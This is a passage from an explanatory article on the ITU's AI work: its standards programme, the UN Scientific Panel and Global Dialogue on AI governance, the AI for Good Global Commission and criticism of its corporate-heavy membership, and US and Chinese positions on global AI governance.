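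### The rest of the programme

In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin said that the ITU had published over 150 AI-related standards and was developing more than 100 others. The programme has clearly grown since then, but the total of over 470 in her 2026 report to the ITU Council includes unfinished work and related publications, so it doesn't show how many standards are in force or in use.

Most of the technical standards are narrower than a listener might expect from Bogdan-Martin's speeches. A list in AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38* includes texts on labelling data in cloud platforms, detecting how drivers behave, and generating computer code. These are useful to engineers, but few address the questions about control and inequality that she discusses on stage.

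The ITU also runs the AI Standards Exchange Database, a catalogue that helps people find existing standards. In *AI for Good 2026*, Seizo Onoe (2026), who directs the ITU's standards bureau, lists seven contributing bodies: the ITU, ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE, the internet standards body IETF, ETSI in Europe and TTA in South Korea. He says the database provides a "full picture" of emerging AI standards, but his list leaves out CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act, so a company that sells in Europe will have to look elsewhere as well.

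Onoe also names a partnership between the ITU and other standards bodies on multimedia authenticity, which concerns how people can tell whether a picture, video or recording is genuine. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's history, an AI generator can hide a watermark in its output, and detection software can search for traces of synthesis. Common formats help most with records and watermarks, since these are useful only if other companies' products can read them. But forgers can still leave them out, and a platform may strip the record when someone uploads the file.

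ISO and IEC have their own joint committee on AI, SC 42, so they and the ITU need to coordinate to avoid writing competing standards. The three organizations arranged an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul for 2 and 3 December 2025, which the ITU (2025) announced as a meeting of standards developers and other interested groups. Such a summit can help divide up the work, but each organization's committees still have to approve the standards.

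Two focus groups are the newest part of the programme. ITU focus groups are temporary and open to outsiders, and they cannot approve standards. Study Group 21 set up one of them, on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines), on 19 February 2026. Yuntao Wang chairs it, with vice-chairs from South Korea and India. Its terms of reference confine it to "multimedia technologies" (ITU, 2026), but the working groups listed by the ITU cover factories, households, hospitals and electricity grids, as well as benchmarking and alignment with human needs.

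The second group works on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The ITU (2026) announced it on 9 July and scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November. Debora Comparin of the French company Thales and Amir Banifatemi are its co-chairs, and it reports to Study Group 17. Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel room for someone. The hotel needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorized the payment. A digitally signed credential can establish both, provided the hotel's system can read it and trusts the issuer. A common standard would help meet those conditions.

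The group also plans benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, a much harder task because it involves predicting how an agent will behave.

### Can consensus keep up?

Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, said there is "absolutely no model" for securing AI agents in an interoperable way and expected a wave of new agent products within months, according to the ITU. A focus group cannot deliver a standard that quickly. The embodied AI group, for instance, first met in May 2026 and will run for one year unless the study group extends it. If a standard based on its findings then took as long as F.748.44 did, it would arrive in early 2028.

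The best reply is that methods last longer than products. A format for credentials can outlast many generations of agents, and testers can replace the questions in a benchmark without rewriting the standard. Starting early also lets companies agree on a format before each has locked its customers into its own. But an early standard can entrench the wrong design. The embodied AI group's terms of reference call the technology immature and rapidly evolving, which is a good reason to study it before writing detailed rules.

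### China's lead

Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. Even a test of knowledge involves political choices, since someone must decide which languages to include and which answer to a question about Taiwan is correct. The ITU's members nevertheless approved F.748.44 through the process used for technical texts.

Chinese institutions have put more effort into this work than most. CAICT leads the evaluation initiative and chairs the embodied AI group, which scheduled its third meeting for October 2026 in Hangzhou. China is also active outside the ITU, in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. SESEC, a European-backed office that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) that the committee includes over 100 Chinese experts and that Chinese experts lead its working groups on data and on computational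 approaches.

SESEC also reports that a standards committee under China's industry ministry finished a domestic standard on embodied AI and got Study Group 21 to start work on an international version. Meanwhile, it says, CAICT used the domestic standard to run a first round of tests with six companies. If the ITU adopts a similar standard, those companies will already know how to meet it.

None of this breaks any rule. Western companies can join and contribute on the same terms. Taddei, who works for the American chipmaker Broadcom, complained at the 2026 summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, and said the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves". Western firms haven't left altogether, as his own post and Comparin's show.

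Defenders of the ITU also point out that technical merit tends to outweigh national interest in its committees. UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a British guide for the telecoms industry, says merit counts for much more than any "country position" in fields such as optical fibre. In that field, engineers can measure which proposal carries a signal further. The example is less reassuring about a benchmark for trustworthy AI, because engineers would first have to agree on what to measure.

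Western governments can also work together outside the ITU. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* describes a network for measuring advanced AI that includes the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The UK coordinates it, and China isn't a member. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. If the two sides develop separate tests, a developing country could face the fragmentation that Bogdan-Martin says standards should prevent.

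### Who can take part, and who has to listen

Formally open standards groups don't give everyone an equal voice. Anyone from an ITU member country can join the embodied AI group free of charge, but its discussions are in English only and some meetings require travel. A large company can pay an engineer to attend for years, which a small regulator or charity usually can't do. Outsiders also lose access at the most important stage, when a study group takes over and only members can read the drafts.

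The ITU has long tried to narrow this gap. Its *Annex to Guidelines on the Establishment of a National Standardization Secretariat* (2014) belongs to a programme called Bridging the Standardization Gap, which helps developing countries organize their participation. Skills training could help too, so Bogdan-Martin's second S supports her first. But a course on AI doesn't pay for an expert's time, and countries that can't spare an expert will mostly use standards that others have written.

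The hardest objection to answer is that no ITU standard obliges frontier AI companies to test a model, publish the results or delay a release. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the standards bureau, told the 2026 summit that standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance because agreement has been hard to reach elsewhere. He may be right, but a developer can take part in that cooperation and still release whatever it likes.

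Governments that buy AI are better placed to use the ITU's work. IDinsight reports that officials at the Geneva meetings repeatedly said they had no reliable way to evaluate AI systems. A health ministry could require every bidder to take the same tests, in the languages its patients speak, and reject those that refuse. F.748.44 could supply part of the method. The ministry would still need its own safety tests and someone qualified to run them.

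## What part does the ITU play in the UN's work on AI governance?

Governments that want to go beyond a common test, for example by limiting what AI companies may release, have to agree on this outside a standards committee. Within the UN, the main forum for this is the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The ITU organizes meetings for the Assembly's AI process, coordinates other UN agencies and gives technical advice. In July 2026 Bogdan-Martin also helped launch a separate commission of company executives and politicians, which the ITU played a much larger part in creating.

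### Who decides and who supports

The ITU's longest-running job in AI governance is coordination inside the UN. A committee of UN agencies created the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020, for a limited period, and put the ITU and UNESCO in charge. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists the group's tasks, including sharing information between agencies, building their own expertise and cooperating on training for member states. The group has no authority over governments or companies. It now has over 50 members, and the ITU calls it a stable institutional mechanism.

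Governments gave the UN a larger role in September 2024 with the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to set up a scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. The resolution restricts the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

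The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees can't join. Their annual report has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicize the evidence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose their authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

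The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI governance. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They pick the topics and write a summary.

| Body | Who decides | What it produces | The ITU's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | UN agencies | Coordination of the UN's own AI work | Leads it with UNESCO |
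| Scientific Panel | The General Assembly appoints the members, who write the report | An annual report without policy prescriptions | Can help through the inter-agency group |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The General Assembly sets the terms, and the co-chairs choose the topics | A co-chairs' summary | Part of the joint secretariat |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Its own members | Calls to action and voluntary initiatives | Provides the vice-chair and the secretariat |

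The resolution requests that the UN Secretary-General arrange support for the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the inter-agency group among others. It doesn't name the ITU as the secretariat. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) lists four offices in the resulting joint secretariat: the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and Guterres's executive office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first session.

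A secretariat can have some influence over which ideas the co-chairs notice, especially when more than 1,500 written submissions arrive before the meeting. But the ITU was also central in 2026 partly because the Assembly scheduled the first session alongside the AI for Good summit. The Assembly scheduled the second session alongside a science and technology forum in New York.

### Her case for a common compass

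Bogdan-Martin set out her view of governance in July 2025, before the Global Dialogue existed, at a similarly named ITU event, the AI Governance Dialogue. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), she said the question was no longer whether to govern AI but how to make governance steer it in the right direction. She compared the UN's agreed principles to a compass, which can show a ship the right way but can't move it. She said countries needed inclusion, capacity and standards to steer.

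On inclusion, she said more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance. She argued that nobody can expect countries to apply safeguards "that they had no role in designing" and that don't suit local conditions. Her idea of capacity covered computing power and data centres, as well as officials who know how to assess, buy and use an AI system.

Her foreword to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the speech's best-known image, that countries need not sail in the same ship or at the same speed but need to navigate "by the same compass". She offered the report as input to the coming Global Dialogue. It includes ten "pillars" for AI governance from the event's co-chairs, who were officials from the United Arab Emirates and France. The ITU (2025) also published the pillars separately. One pillar is that all countries need a seat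 at the table.

The compass image suits the ITU, whose members range from the United States to countries with hardly any computing power, because it lets each government choose its own laws and timetable. It is less helpful when one country's choices endanger another, because governments then also need to move at some minimum speed. For example, if a laboratory in a lightly regulated country releases a model that helps people attack computer networks, stricter rules in neighboring countries won't keep the attacks out.

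Opening the Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026, Bogdan-Martin said the UN could be proud that it had "moved much faster" on AI than on the internet (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). She recalled that the internet had been reaching homes for a decade before the world gathered in Geneva to discuss it at the World Summit on the Information Society, while the gathering on AI came three years after generative AI went mainstream.

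It did get to a meeting sooner. But the internet summit ended with a declaration and a plan of action that governments had negotiated, while the Dialogue was set up to end with a summary by its chairs. AI is also moving faster than the early internet did. The Scientific Panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times in three years.

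### Guterres asks for red lines

At the same opening, Guterres warned more bluntly that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that people would either govern it together or "let it govern us". IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would ban whatever their benefits.

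Guterres's most specific red line concerns weapons. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that humans must keep control over every use of force. He called for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the automated transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He renewed the call for controls on autonomous weapons at the Dialogue, even though the Assembly had excluded military AI from that meeting's agenda.

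Neither Bogdan-Martin's opening remarks nor her 2025 governance speech contains any red lines. She quoted Pope Leo XIV on dialogue as a way to reach "a set of basic agreements", without saying what the agreements should forbid. She differs from Guterres on this partly because of their jobs. He speaks to the Security Council about war, while she runs a technical agency whose members disagree about whether it should work on AI governance at all. Still, her role allows her to say which civilian uses of AI she thinks governments should ban. Her silence on this keeps her on good terms with more governments, but it also gives them fewer specific proposals to debate.

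The balance between the two may soon change. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, and it is unclear whether his successor will want red lines. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) argues that his departure comes at a critical moment for AI governance.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The Dialogue had no mandate to make rules. Over two days, participants discussed AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for writing a non-binding summary.

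The consultations beforehand may be more useful to future negotiators than the speeches. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Bogdan-Martin's emphasis on skills and access is thus closer to governments' priorities than to those of most other participants, which is unsurprising because governments elect her. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, though, so they aren't a representative sample of world opinion.

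Opinions of the meeting were mixed. At a discussion later in July, which Tabassi and colleagues summarized without naming the speakers, several participants called the outcome a glass half full. They welcomed a UN report on AI that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one saw the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

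The Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments will use these when they review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Dialogue, which so far has a mandate for only one more meeting. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

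Moving the meeting to New York won't satisfy everyone. According to the ITU, Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organization in Nairobi, has complained that discussions of AI governance take place disproportionately in Geneva.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

States control the Dialogue, but the ITU had much more freedom with the AI for Good Global Commission. Bogdan-Martin launched the commission on 2 July 2026 with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Kagame and Benioff are co-chairs, Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat.

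ITEdgeNews published the full list of 44 founding members. Twenty-seven come from companies or investment funds, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eight are national leaders or ministers, from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Six, including Bogdan-Martin, represent intergovernmental organizations. One leads the trade body GSMA. The other two are a priest who runs a technology foundation and the chair of The B Team, a non-profit group of business leaders. None represents a university, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has a seat.

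The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* states that its purpose is to find practical ways to build trust, support responsible innovation and strengthen people's abilities, "not simply to advance dialogue". Its subjects range from data in many languages to the concentration of computing power and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement. The members can't make rules, even for their own companies. They meet once a year at the AI for Good summit and issue calls to action, which they are supposed to combine with concrete initiatives.

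The ITU modelled the new body on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. That commission also brings together public officials and executives, and tries to influence policy and investment through reports, targets and advocacy. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of the commission's work. The share was roughly 70% in 2010, however. Cheaper phones and private investment in networks explain much of the improvement, and it's very hard to say how much the commission contributed.

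The model may also fit AI less well than it fitted broadband. Network operators wanted more customers, so their interests mostly matched the public's. The same is true of access to AI, and several members of the new Commission sell the chips, cloud services and mobile connections that wider access would require. Safety can set those interests against each other, since a company may lose money if it delays a model or lets outsiders inspect it. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) similarly predicted that the group would struggle to agree on concrete goals and would have its best chance of success with people who lack internet access.

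### The missing members

In an open letter released during the summit, more than 45 civil society organizations, academics and other experts objected to the Commission's membership. Signatories of ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and Bonyo. The letter praises the ITU's long support for the "multistakeholder" approach to internet governance, in which civil society and researchers take part alongside governments and companies, but says the Commission is hard to reconcile with that approach.

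The signatories asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the Commission, and for a regular channel for outside expertise. They also asked the ITU to explain how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, a reasonable question since all three deal with trust, access and risk in the same city in the same fortnight. They requested a meeting with Bogdan-Martin that week.

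One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that organizations working with vulnerable people hear first from those whom AI harms. Her point is practical as well as democratic, since the head of a cloud company is unlikely to be the first to hear that a benefits algorithm has cut off a disabled claimant. (Stokel-Walker's article wrongly calls Bogdan-Martin the "UN Secretary-General", which is Guterres's title.)

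The ITU does not appear to have replied publicly, but the AI for Good Global Commission has changed the *About Us* page on its website. An earlier version said that the Commission brought together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. The Commission later removed civil society from that list and added that "New Commissioners are set to join", bringing a wider range of perspectives. The page doesn't mention the letter. Removing civil society makes the description more accurate, and the new appointments may give the signatories what they wanted, depending on whom the ITU chooses.

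Access Now, a digital rights group that did not sign the letter, criticized the whole summit. Its senior humanitarian officer, Giulio Coppi, said that the Global Dialogue had "sounded the alarm bells" about AI's humanitarian risks while the summit spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good". The group held its own event, *Not AI for Good*, on technology companies' roles in humanitarian work and defence contracting. Access Now had delivered a statement on human rights at the Dialogue, so its complaint was more about the ITU's event than the wider UN process.

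The complaint is also older than the Commission. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), the researcher Abeba Birhane, a keynote speaker at the 2025 summit, said that a "corporate agenda" had completely overtaken the summit. She pointed to the robots on display and the number of technology executives on stage. Bogdan-Martin would have trouble running a summit on AI without the companies that build it, but she chose to give them 27 of the Commission's 44 seats.

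### Washington and Beijing

The two countries that lead in AI limit the UN's role the most. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios (2025) reported the statement alongside the General Assembly's launch meeting for the Global Dialogue, but the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* places it at the Security Council the day before that meeting.

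CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* calls the statement a sharper break with earlier American policy than Washington's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that year. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hinder AI adoption.

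This position is compatible with Washington's nomination of Bogdan-Martin for a second term, because Kratsios objected to centralized control, which her office doesn't have. An American at the head of the ITU can also monitor its standards work, in which Chinese institutions are very active. Washington has also taken part in the UN process. It let the 2025 resolution pass without asking for a vote, and the White House adviser it sent to the first Dialogue spoke about adoption and economic growth.

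China supports a role for the UN but is also building its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, tentatively based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarized said that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The United States has also been gathering partners, and in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI that favours economic growth.

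At the 2026 summit, Bogdan-Martin's deputy, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. That leaves what he called "national frameworks applied globally", along with the policies that companies apply to users wherever they live. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said on stage that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

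Lamanauskas is probably right for now, but his alternative fits badly with Bogdan-Martin's demand for inclusion. If the rules that matter come from Washington, Brussels, Beijing and a few companies, the 100 or more countries without a voice will live under safeguards they had no part in designing. Bogdan-Martin warned about this outcome in 2025.

### Does convening change what anyone does?

The Scientific Panel's report is the clearest product of the UN's convening so far. It exists because governments negotiated a mandate for it, and it gives countries that can't assess frontier models an independent account of what those models do. The report could affect policy even without a treaty, since ministries can use its findings to draft laws, though it is too early to know whether any have.

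Convening can also raise money. The ITU announced in July 2026 that Partner2Connect, its coalition for collecting pledges to expand internet access, had passed its target of $100 billion. Some of that money may never be spent, and telecoms companies may have pledged investments they had already planned. But the total is large enough that some of it may well be investment that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

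In 2025, Bogdan-Martin gave the smaller example of a government representative who asked the others at the table for help during a lunch at the ITU's governance event. She called this a reminder that dialogue can become "a catalyst for real cooperation", but didn't name the country or say what help it received.

There is much less sign of an effect on the companies that build the most advanced AI. According to the ITU's account of the Commission's first meeting, members called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and real-world solutions. The account includes no promise by any company to test a model differently, share information about an accident or delay a release. Stokel-Walker suggests that the Commission could make it harder for companies and states to act alone. For that to happen, its calls to action would have to be specific enough for outsiders to notice when a member ignores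 one.

Governments have usually imposed the obligations that companies have accepted. California, for instance, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and its officials have worked with New York's on a common definition of an incident. The participants whose views Tabassi and colleagues recorded doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than invent new frameworks.
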